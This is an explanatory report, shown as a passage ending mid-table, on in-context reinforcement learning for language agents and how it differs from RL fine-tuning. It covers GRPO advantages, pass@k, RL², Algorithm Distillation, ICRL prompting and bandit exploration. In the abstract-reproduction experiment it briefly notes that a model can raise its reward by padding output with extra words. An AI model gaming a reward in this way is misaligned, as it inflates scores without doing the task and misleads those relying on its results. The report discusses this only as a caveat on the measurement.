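# In-context reinforcement learning for language agents, and how it differs from standard RL fine-tuning

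## Background: language agents, rewards and weight updates

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to collect reward. Standard RL fine-tuning and in-context reinforcement learning (in-context RL) both improve a model's performance on a task through trial, error and reward. Fine-tuning does this by updating the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and does not keep a record of the attempts. In-context RL leaves the weights fixed, and the model improves by using a record in its input of earlier attempts and how they turned out.

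### An agent in a maze

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation. It becomes a language agent when a program treats part of that continuation as an action, carries it out in a game, a website or a code repository, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Studies of agent training still follow the formulation of this loop in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ based on the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains everything so far. The model may also write "thoughts", reasoning that doesn't change the environment but stays in the context and can guide later actions.

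This report uses a small text maze, a grid of four squares by four, as its running example. The agent knows the size of the grid and its own starting square, but it never sees the map. A key is somewhere inside, and a locked exit is somewhere in the outer wall. The agent can write up, down, left or right, and after each move it gets one sentence of feedback: it moved, hit a wall, picked up the key, or reached the exit without the key. Hitting a wall uses up a move, and the attempt ends after 20 moves. The example is a simplified version of the mazes in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026), where the player must find a key and a treasure before leaving, also with a hidden map and a limited number of steps.

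RL usually describes such a task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the maze, the state consists of the map, the agent's square, whether it holds the key and how many moves remain. The reward is 1 for leaving through the exit and 0 for every other move.

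An episode is one attempt, from the starting square to the exit or the last move, and a trajectory is the record of what happened in it. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 1$, an episode in the maze has a return of 1 if the agent gets out and 0 if it does not. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent gets a higher return for getting out sooner: about 0.63 on the tenth move and about 0.38 on the twentieth. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and RL aims to find a policy with a high expected return.

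The agent cannot observe the state, because the state includes the map, which is hidden. The usual remedy is to use the history in place of the state. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a set of RL tasks for language models that includes a text maze, defines the state as all the text so far. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the agent's past actions and observations. This works within an episode. From "right, wall; up, moved; right, moved", the agent can work out where it is and where one wall stands. But the history starts empty in each episode, so the agent loses what it found out about the map in its last attempt unless someone keeps the text.

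### Weights and context

A language agent's weights, $\theta$, and its context, $c$, determine the probability of each action $a$ it might take next. Researchers call these probabilities the agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$. Changing the agent's behavior requires changing $\theta$ or $c$.

Changing a model's weights requires training. Moeini and colleagues explain that choosing an action needs only a forward pass through the network, while a weight update usually needs a backward pass as well, which takes much more memory and computation in a large model. Deployed models normally run with frozen weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that they can still adapt, because their output changes with the text they are given.

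This adaptation is usually called in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the idea widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They put worked examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete, and updated no weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. On some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, it did poorly even with examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. In these tests, GPT-3 was given correct solutions as examples. It made no attempts of its own and received no reward.

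A model may not use the information in its context. Potapov ran a few tests on mazes of five squares by four, with rivers that carry the player along and pits that move it elsewhere. GPT-5.5 solved about 30% when it had only the raw history of moves and replies, and 60% when it was prompted to write notes before each move. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 40% to 70%. The notes added no new observations, since everything in them followed from the history. Four lighter models solved none of these mazes even with notes. The number of runs was small, but the results suggest that a record of past attempts helps only as far as a model's weights enable it to make sense of that record.

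### Standard RL fine-tuning, step by step

Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. In standard RL fine-tuning, one round goes like this:

1. The trainer picks a task and has the model attempt it several times. Every attempt starts from the same opening text, and none contains anything from the others.
2. A checker scores each attempt. In the maze the score is 1 or 0.
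3. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an attempt did than some baseline.
4. An optimizer changes the weights so that actions from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and actions from attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. After one or a few such updates the trainer discards the attempts and samples new ones from the changed model.

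The mathematics behind step 4 is the policy gradient. In the form that Xi and colleagues give, with $R(\tau)$ for the reward of a whole trajectory $\tau$, it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward, and each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely. The reward sets how far to move. This estimate is very noisy when it uses the raw reward, so trainers replace the reward with an advantage.

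Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward, which is often about as large as the model. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) dropped that network and used the average score of the group of attempts as the baseline. They called the resulting algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and Xi and colleagues describe it as the most commonly used RL algorithm for language agents.

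Suppose the model attempts the maze four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and subtracting it from each reward gives advantages of 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5.

| Attempt | What happened | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found the key, then the exit | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | Walked into the same wall until the moves ran out | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
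| 3 | Found the exit, then the key, and ran out of moves on the way back | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | Found the key, then the exit | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The last column shows the advantages after dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the original algorithm does. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when rewards are either 0 or 1 and $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This is 0.5 for an evenly split group like the one here, so the division doubles every advantage. The effect is larger when the split is uneven. With one success in four, the division changes the advantages from +0.75 and −0.25 to about +1.73 and −0.58, so a rare success on a hard task has more weight. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation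 can make training unstable on very easy or very hard tasks. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out.

In basic GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so individual moves are not scored separately. The objective also limits how far one update can shift the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

When all four attempts fail, the mean and every advantage are 0, so the task does not change the weights. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such cases zero-variance prompts. These cases are common. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, Bay and Yearick give the chance that all $G$ attempts in a group score the same as $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, this is about 66% with groups of eight. Across about 215,000 mathematics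 problems with known solve rates, they put the average at 44% for the same group size.

The method still works well on the kind of task used in training. Xi and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, sampling eight attempts per task. Its success rate there rose from 26.6% to 92.0%, but its average gain in four other environments was 3.1 points. Training the same model on BabyAI, a grid world, lowered its score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 28.6 to 10.3.

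### The attempt that found the map

Attempts 2 and 3 in the table have the same advantage, −0.5, but attempt 3 produced much more useful information. The agent found one wall in attempt 2 and both the key and the exit in attempt 3. If it could read the record of attempt 3, it might well go straight to the key and then the exit on its next try. The training objective doesn't reward this information, because the agent never reads the record in later attempts. Since all of an attempt's tokens share one advantage, the update even makes the moves that led the agent to find the exit less likely.

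An RL agent has to divide its moves between exploration and exploitation. Exploration is acting to find out more about the environment, such as stepping onto a square the agent has not visited. Exploitation is using what the agent already knows to collect reward, such as walking a known route to the exit.

Standard RL fine-tuning rewards exploration that leads to success within the episode. The agent had to search for the key in attempts 1 and 4 too, and those searches earned full credit because they led to success within 20 moves. With a limit of 40 moves, attempt 3 would probably have succeeded as well. Exploration that helps only after the episode has ended goes unrewarded, and the amount of such exploration depends on how long the search takes compared with the episode.

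*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that in most navigation tasks with hidden layouts, the best plan over two episodes is to use the first to gather information and locate the target, then take the most efficient route in the second. An objective that scores each episode alone cannot favour that plan. The paper therefore proposes training over several episodes, so that later rewards count towards earlier actions.

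Standard training can retain the map only if the trainer uses the same maze repeatedly. Successful routes then become increasingly likely, and the weights come to encode that maze's map, so the agent no longer needs to explore it. In a new maze, the agent has to search again, using whatever general search habits it learned in training.

### Counting success over several attempts

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in $k$ attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it for Codex, a model that writes programs, and counted an attempt as successful if the program passed the tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

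Running exactly $k$ attempts per task gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore drew a larger number $n$, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged the following quantity over all problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no success. In the maze, $n = 4$ and $c = 2$. For $k = 2$ there are six pairs, and only the pair of attempts 2 and 3 contains no success, so the estimate is $1 - 1/6 = 5/6$, or about 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that it is biased to compute the estimate directly from the measured success rate of 0.5, which would give $1 - (1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.75$.

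Experiments with Codex show that exploration and exploitation favor different sampling temperatures, which control how varied a model's outputs are. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 when a single sample had to be correct and 0.8 when at least one of 100 samples had to be correct.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula assumes independent attempts. An agent that reads its earlier attempts breaks this assumption, because its third attempt depends on its first two. Jiang and colleagues still use the labels pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 for such agents. In that case, each figure must be a direct count of the tasks solved by the first, second or third attempt, taken in the order the agent made them. A count that rises with more attempts doesn't prove that the agent is learning. An agent that forgets everything between attempts and has a 50% chance of success each time will,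 on average, solve 50% of its mazes in one attempt and 87.5% within three.

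## What the term means and what it is used for

### The definition

Moeini and colleagues write the choice of an action in in-context RL as

$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_t, C_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the current state, $C_t$ is the context, and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed throughout the test. The simplest context is the whole trajectory so far, including its states, actions and rewards, and it can span many episodes. The definition also requires the agent to collect more reward as $C_t$ grows, as long as the added context is relevant to the task. Moeini and colleagues call this in-context improvement.

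A language model reads text, so somebody has to decide how to write down a past attempt. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, make this decision part of the definition. Before episode $t$, the context is

$$C_t = (\phi(\tau_1, r_1), \dots, \phi(\tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1}))$$

where $\tau_i$ is an earlier trajectory, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\phi$ is a function that turns the two into text. In the maze, $\phi$ might copy out all 20 moves with the replies and add "Reward: 0". It might also shorten the attempt to "the exit is in the east wall, third row". Kwon and colleagues call the first kind direct in-context RL, and they see the choice of $\phi$ as the main difference between methods. A poor choice can throw away the map. If $\phi$ kept only the rewards, the agent from the maze would start its fourth attempt with a list of zeros.

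Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, measure this kind of learning by regret, the reward that an agent misses over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy for the task:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{e=1}^{T} \left( J^\star - \mathbb{E}[G_e] \right)$$

$J^\star$ is the best expected return in one episode, and $G_e$ is the agent's return in episode $e$. In a maze that someone with a map can leave within 20 moves, $J^\star$ is 1. An agent that fails once and then succeeds twice has a regret of 1 over three episodes. An agent that never learns from its context has an expected regret of 1.5 if it succeeds half the time, but only 0.3 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Low regret can come from skill the model already had, so showing in-context improvement also requires reporting the success rate for each attempt in order.

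### From recurrent memory to learning histories

Moeini and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2016, including *RL²*, in which Duan, Schulman and colleagues set out to learn a learning algorithm instead of designing one. They used a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state (a list of numbers that serves as its memory) from each step to the next. At every step the network received the environment's new state, the last action, the last reward and a flag showing whether the episode had ended.

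Duan and colleagues defined a trial as a series of episodes in one fixed task. The hidden state carried over between episodes and reset when a new trial began. Training maximised the reward of the whole trial. Since each trial brought a different task, a fixed routine earned little reward, and the network had to use its past rewards to work out what the current task required. The name *RL²* refers to the two levels of learning. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the weights change slowly, once every several episodes, while the hidden state adapts quickly between updates.

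One test was the multi-armed bandit, a set of levers that each pay out with an unknown probability. With ten levers and 100 pulls, the trained network collected 83.5 on average, against 49.9 for random pulls and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method with strong optimality guarantees. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network collected less than the Gittins index (438.9 against 463.7). On random tasks with ten states and five actions, it scored higher than every other method over ten episodes (156.2 against 150.2 for the next best) but lower than the best one over 100 episodes (1,913.7 against 1,973.9).

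To find out what limited the network's performance on the large bandit, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to copy the choices of the Gittins method. The trained network performed as well as the Gittins method, so the architecture could represent a better strategy than RL had found.

Six years later, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, made copying the whole method, and Moeini and colleagues credit them with the term "in-context reinforcement learning". Algorithm Distillation has two stages. An ordinary RL algorithm first learns many separate tasks, and the researchers save everything it did in each, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones. A transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models, then learns to predict each action from the history before it. With $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$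 for the history in task $n$ and $o_t^{(n)}$ for the current observation, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

For example, an agent might spend hundreds of episodes in one maze, wandering in the early ones and walking to the key and then the exit in the late ones. To predict an action halfway through the saved history, the transformer has to infer how good the agent has become and what it would do next after slightly more learning. The history must span several episodes because a single episode shows no progress. Laskin and colleagues also trained a version on expert trajectories alone, which show no progress either, and it did much worse on bandits.

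Their other tests included Dark Key-to-Door, a task related to the maze in this report's running example. The agent has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a nine-by-nine grid. The key and the door can each be in any of the 81 squares, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. The agent can tell it has found something only from the rewards.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues later objected that such agents were "explicitly trained to produce this behavior". Moeini and colleagues accept that this may be true of methods that copy learning histories, but reject it for methods like *RL²*, where training rewards good actions and the network learns for itself how to use its history.

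Research on in-context reinforcement learning also extends beyond language. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 928 million weights on 209 control tasks from ten domains, including robot manipulation, heating and ventilation, and driving. They held back another 46 tasks for testing. When the agent started the training tasks with an empty context, its scores rose from episode to episode in most domains. On held-out tasks in four domains, it reached between 78% and 102% of the demonstrator's performance, but Polubarov and colleagues had first filled its context with expert demonstrations. Learning from demonstrations is a different ability from learning by trial and error.

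### Does the forward pass run an RL algorithm?

A common hypothesis for the observed in-context improvement is that the network carries out an RL algorithm during its forward pass, with the context as its data. Moeini and colleagues reserve the term "in-context RL" for this process and treat the improvement as a consequence of it. Many papers on language models use the term for the improvement itself.

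In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) defend the hypothesis with what they call a duck test. They infer that a frozen language model is probably an RL algorithm if it behaves like one, that is, if it gets higher rewards as its context grows, trades off exploration and exploitation, and does worse when the context is short or the rewards are missing.

Song and colleagues also rely on a bandit experiment by Laskin and colleagues, in which the better payoffs were on odd-numbered levers 95% of the time during training and on even-numbered levers 95% of the time in the test. A network that had only memorised where rewards tend to be would have kept pulling odd levers, but the one trained by Algorithm Distillation adapted, and did so better than *RL²*. Song and colleagues conclude that the only plausible explanation is an RL algorithm in the forward pass.

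That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because a network can improve with context in other ways. Moeini and colleagues describe one for the early systems, in which the network identifies which of its training tasks the new one resembles and then acts as if it were in that task. An agent trained on 50 mazes could use the first few walls to recognise the maze it was in and follow a stored route. Its success would rise with context, but it would fail in a maze it had not trained on. The reversed bandits are evidence against this explanation for Algorithm Distillation on bandits, but they do not show whether it applies to a language model in a text game.

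Whether in-context RL counts as RL also depends on how RL is defined. Moeini and colleagues include any algorithm that learns to solve sequential decision problems, such as imitation learning. Kwon and colleagues find that frozen language models draw mostly on the trajectories in the prompt and very little on the rewards, and they conclude that this is ordinary in-context learning. Under the wider definition, an agent that imitates its own past attempts might still qualify. This part of the disagreement is about terminology, but experimenters can test whether the rewards make a difference by changing them.

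Mathematical results show that the hypothesis is possible. Moeini and colleagues report a proof by Wang and colleagues that a transformer can perform temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating future reward, in its forward pass. The required weights also emerged in training. But the proof covers networks that estimate values using a simplified form of attention, not language models that choose actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the claim that a language model's forward pass implicitly performs RL, which goes further than the proof. The next sentence of the textbook uses the phrase "(apparent) reinforcement learning", which fits the evidence better.

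### Current uses of the name

The simplest use is prompting. The user gives a frozen model the task, its earlier responses and their scores, then asks it to try again, as Song and colleagues do. Because this requires no training, it works even with a model available only through a company's interface. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term in this sense, describing a program that adds each new state, action and reward to the prompt and calls the model again. The same model can also simulate the environment and compute the rewards, but they recommend a separate one so that the agent does not benefit from the environment's hidden information.

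Other methods rewrite the experience before the model reads it. The best known is Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), in which the model writes a reflection after each episode and reads it in the next. Kwon and colleagues also count such methods as in-context RL, with $\phi$ summarising the experience.

A third group of researchers fine-tunes the model to get better at learning from its context. LaMer (Jiang and colleagues) and ORBIT (Lin and colleagues) both do this through multi-episode training. The weights change during training, then stay fixed while the agent makes its attempts at a new task.

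The term also refers to a different method. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) teach a model to call tools such as a search engine. Trainers often fine-tune a model on worked examples of tool use before RL, because a model that cannot yet use a tool rarely earns a reward with it. Collecting enough examples is expensive, so Ye and colleagues skip that stage and put a few examples in the prompt during RL. The examples help the model make successful calls, and GRPO updates the weights on those attempts as usual. As training proceeds, they remove the examples one at a time until none remain.

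The method needed only three example questions, with solutions written by GPT-5.2. The reward combined the accuracy of the final answer with a score for correct format, and the updates excluded text returned by the search engine. On five sets of difficult questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights averaged 40.2% correct, compared with 31.1% for the strongest competing method. With 7 billion weights, the averages were 49.1% and 41.8%.

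These are good results for a method of training tool use, but they don't show whether a model can learn from its own attempts. The examples came from another model, and no training attempt included a record of an earlier one. At test time the prompt contains no examples or history, so the improvement comes entirely from the updated weights. By Moeini and colleagues' definition, this is standard RL fine-tuning with examples temporarily added to the prompt.

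### Borderline cases

Four conditions together distinguish in-context RL from related methods: the weights stay fixed at test time, the experience is the agent's own, there is a reward, and later behavior depends on earlier attempts. The table compares the methods on these conditions and also shows where each method stores what it has learned and what erases it. The last row describes ordinary RL that continues on the test task itself.

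| Method | Weights change at test time? | Own experience? | Reward? | Later behavior depends on earlier attempts? | Where it stores what it learned | What erases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | No | No, someone else's solutions | No, correct answers instead | No | Context | Removing the examples |
| Best-of-N sampling | No | Yes | Yes, to pick the best response | No | Nowhere | Nothing to erase |
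| Reflexion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reflections in the context | Clearing the reflections |
| Standard RL fine-tuning | No | In training only | In training only | No | Weights | Further training |
| Tool-use method of Ye and colleagues | No | In training only, with borrowed examples | In training only | No | Weights | Further training |
| Multi-episode training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weights for general strategy, context for the current task | Further training for the weights, the end of the trial for the context |
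| RL on the test task itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the weights | Weights | Further training |

Few-shot prompting is closer to in-context RL than it may appear from the table. It would be direct in-context RL if the examples in the prompt were the model's own scored attempts, including failures. Best-of-N sampling also produces scored attempts, but they are never added to the model's context. It draws N responses independently and uses the scores only to choose one, which is why Song and colleagues class it as search.

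The entry for standard RL fine-tuning describes normal use, where every attempt starts from an empty history. A user can also give such a model its earlier attempts, and the model might then learn from them in context even though its training did not require it. An experiment can therefore vary how a model is trained separately from what it may read at test time.

A model can lose what it has learned in context well before the task ends, because the context has a limited size. Polubarov and colleagues' agent drops its oldest step whenever the context is full, so in a long series of mazes with the same map, it would eventually lose the attempt that first found the key. Kwon and colleagues show the model at most ten earlier attempts, chosen at random when there are more than ten. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by stopping after three episodes, so the full record fits into 32,768 tokens.

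Fine-tuning has no such limit on the length of the record, but it changes weights that are shared between tasks, so training on one task can make the model worse at another. After Xi and colleagues trained a model on a grid world, its score in a simulated shop fell by almost two thirds. Clearing a context removes only the information in it and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Two comparisons under one name

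The first answer in the table is "no" in every row but the last. Standard RL fine-tuning changes a model's weights before the test and leaves them fixed during it. This timing matters because the claim that in-context RL beats RL can refer to two quite different experiments.

Laskin and colleagues gave the same new task to two learners. One was an RL algorithm that started from scratch and updated its weights as it went. The other was a transformer that had already trained on that algorithm's histories from many related tasks, and it learned the new task from its context, with its weights frozen. The transformer needed fewer attempts to reach a similar level, but that advantage has to be weighed against its earlier training.

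The other experiment compares two RL fine-tuned models, one trained with rewards for single episodes and the other with rewards over whole series of episodes. Neither changes its weights at test time. Studies of language agents that report an advantage over RL usually make this comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with models trained with PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms. Lin and colleagues compared ORBIT with the same base model trained on the same tasks with a reward for single episodes. If the model with multi-episode training does better, that is evidence for one way of doing RL fine-tuning over another. It is not evidence that a user could get the same benefit from a prompt without fine-tuning.

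Jiang and colleagues also tested the base model without any fine-tuning. With Reflexion, that model could learn only from its context, and it did far worse than the best models trained with standard RL fine-tuning on single episodes. In the same study, however, a model trained to learn in context outperformed standard RL fine-tuning.

Weights and context can also work together during deployment. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) treats them as two channels for adaptation, and its findings suggest that RL with automatically checkable rewards can improve how agents use their stored experience. In such a system, updating the weights changes how the agent uses that experience, and the experience changes which attempts the next update learns from. Measuring how much each channel contributes would therefore require switching off one at a time.

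## Giving a frozen model its own attempts and scores

Song and colleagues show a frozen model its own scored attempts, a method they call ICRL prompting. The program that runs the method does not summarise or correct the attempts.

### Three attempts at one puzzle

Each episode has four steps:

1. The program builds a prompt from all earlier attempts with their rewards, a description of the task and an instruction.
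2. The model writes a new attempt.
3. A scorer gives the attempt one or more numbers. The scorer can be a fixed rule, the environment, a separate reward model or the same language model with a different prompt.
4. The program stores the attempt, with the word "Reward" in front of each number, and returns to step 1.

The instruction tells the model either to explore, by giving a response unlike any earlier one, or to exploit, by using the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. In the Preset version, the program alternates between the two. In the Autonomous version, the model reads both options and picks one.

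One of the test tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each number once and only basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 wrote each solution in three steps. Another call to GPT-4.1 then scored each step by whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, with 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". Song and colleagues give this record for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, with step rewards in brackets:

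| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9, 13 (3) | 13 − 6 = 7, leaving 7, 9 (0) | 9 × 7 = 63 (0) | 3 |
| 2 | 10 + 4 = 14, leaving 9, 13, 14 (0) | 14 + 9 = 23, leaving 13, 23 (0) | 23 + 13 = 36 (0) | 0 |
| 3 | 9 + 10 = 19, leaving 4, 13, 19 (3) | 19 − 13 = 6, leaving 4, 6 (3) | 6 + 4 = 10 (0) | 6 |

All three attempts fail, so a single score for the final answer would be 0 each time. The step rewards are much more useful because they locate the mistake in attempt 3 at the last step, where multiplying 6 by 4 would have given 24. They also show that attempt 1 began well (13 − 9 = 4, and 4 × 6 = 24). The record only illustrates the format, because the same puzzle, with a solution, is among the five worked examples in the task description. A correct fourth attempt would therefore not show that the model had learned from its rewards.

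### Results against other ways of retrying

Song and colleagues compared ICRL prompting with best-of-N sampling, Reflexion and Self-Refine. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own response in words and revises it, normally without a reward. The table gives the Preset version's score where both versions have results.

| Test | Model | Source of the reward | ICRL prompting | Best-of-N | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
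|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, puzzles solved | GPT-4.1 | The same model | 90% | 49% | 47% | 44% |
| ScienceWorld, best return out of 100 | GPT-4.1 mini | The environment | 88 | 75 | 83 | 74 |
| AIME, problems solved | Qwen3-32B | A separate reward model | 46.7% | Not tested | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| HMMT, problems solved | Qwen3-32B | A separate reward model | 33.3% | Not tested | 16.7% | 23.3% |

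The most striking result is on Game of 24, where a puzzle counted as solved if any of 50 attempts passed an exact arithmetic check. Best-of-N used the same check to pick its answers. With one ordinary step-by-step attempt per puzzle, GPT-4.1 solved only 6% of the 100 puzzles. If every puzzle were equally hard, 50 independent attempts at that rate would solve about 95% of them. Best-of-N solved 49%, which suggests that the model keeps missing the solution to many puzzles when it starts over each time, and that seeing its failed attempts helps it find a different approach.

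GPT-4.1 supplied both the attempts and the rewards in this test, so the prompt contained no outside information about whether an answer was right. The method can still work if judging a step is easier than finding one. For example, with two numbers left, the scorer has only a few operations to check. Song and colleagues expect self-scoring to have a lower ceiling than an external reward. A user would also need the arithmetic check, or something like it, to find the correct answer among the 50.

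In the creative writing test, GPT-4.1 also wrote four paragraphs, each ending with a randomly chosen sentence, and scored their coherence from 1 to 10. In a separate evaluation, a language model chose between pairs of passages, with a correction for length. ICRL prompting's passage from the 50th episode had a win rate of 93.8% against the best of 50 independent passages, 86.3% against Self-Refine and 59.5% against Reflexion. After another 50 episodes, ICRL prompting's coherence score was still rising, while Self-Refine's had levelled off and then declined. These results depend on language models' judgments of quality, since a language model provided both the reward and the final evaluation.

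ScienceWorld is closer to the maze because the agent has to act in an environment. It consists of 30 science tasks in a house described in text, and the agent earns points for reaching subgoals. In one task, the agent must change the state of water. In an example record, two consecutive failed attempts both start with going to the bathroom (3 points) and focusing on the water there (66 points). The agent then tries different things with a cup, a sink and a stove, and ends with 71 points in one attempt and 69 in the other. The agent sensibly kept the moves that had earned points, but this did not guarantee progress.

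The mathematics results are less clear. On AIME and HMMT, two difficult competitions for school students, Song and colleagues used open models so that they could put the models' full reasoning back into the prompt. In its thinking mode, Qwen3-32B scored 80.0% on AIME with ICRL prompting and 83.3% with Self-Refine. On HMMT, ICRL prompting and Reflexion tied at 60.0%. Most of the scores are multiples of 3.33, as they would be with 30 problems, so some of the differences amount to a single problem. These tests also left out best-of-N, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain over a single attempt (from 22.5% to 46.7% on AIME without thinking mode) came just from having more tries.

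### Removing the rewards and the history

Song and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time. Results got worse when they set every reward to 0 or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt, and much worse when they just told the model to produce something different each time, with no rewards. This is evidence that ICRL prompting does more than collect varied guesses. The exploration instruction was unnecessary, since always telling the model to exploit worked about as well as the two full versions.

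Another test used 30 research papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. The model was given only a paper's title and had to reproduce the abstract, with a reward equal to the share of the real abstract's wording it recovered. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 and Reflexion scored 0.46, while ICRL prompting reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. The model could not have memorised these abstracts, so the result suggests that it used the reward to guide its search. But the reward doesn't penalise extra words, so a model can also raise its score by writing longer abstracts.

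Song and colleagues also randomly changed the rewards on attempts shown to Qwen3-32B and measured the response of its attention heads, the parts of the network that determine how much weight it gives to different pieces of text. Of 2,048 heads, 597 gave significantly more or less weight to an attempt depending on its reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The rewards therefore affect the model's attention, but this does not show that they improve its next attempt. In later experiments by Kwon and colleagues, false or missing rewards barely changed how much models improved.

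### Why frozen models explore poorly

How much an agent can learn from a record of past attempts depends on what it tried. If the agent in the maze walks into the same wall every time, it learns nothing new from a longer record. Researchers have studied this problem mainly with bandits, where the agent chooses which lever to pull next and doesn't have to work out a map or route.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit with five levers. The best lever gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. They varied the prompt through five yes-or-no choices, which gave 32 designs, but cost limited them to testing GPT-4 on only some of these. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a history that an outside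 program had summarized as the number of pulls and average reward for each lever.

The model usually failed by abandoning the best lever early and never returning to it. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of its 500-round runs. More rounds cannot fix the problem, because an agent that never pulls a lever gets no new evidence about it. Short tests can also hide this failure. Over 100 rounds, the basic prompt had a higher median reward than the successful one, because some runs found the best lever by luck and stayed with it.

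GPT-4 did better with a summary of the history than with the raw list. In 200-round tests, it never pulled the best lever in the second half in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the raw list. Averages are easy to compute for five levers, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that more complex tasks may have no such simple summary. In the maze, for example, an outside program would have to draw the map.

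*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) reports a different remedy. The models sorted customers' questions into categories, such as "declined transfer", without seeing a list of the categories. After each guess, the model learned only whether it was right. Each question was new, so the model had to apply what it had learned from earlier ones. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) on two sets of questions, one with 77 categories and the other with 150.

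| Earlier guesses in the prompt | 77 categories: accuracy at start and end | 150 categories: accuracy at start and end |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 17.2%, 10.4% | 24.6%, 29.2% |
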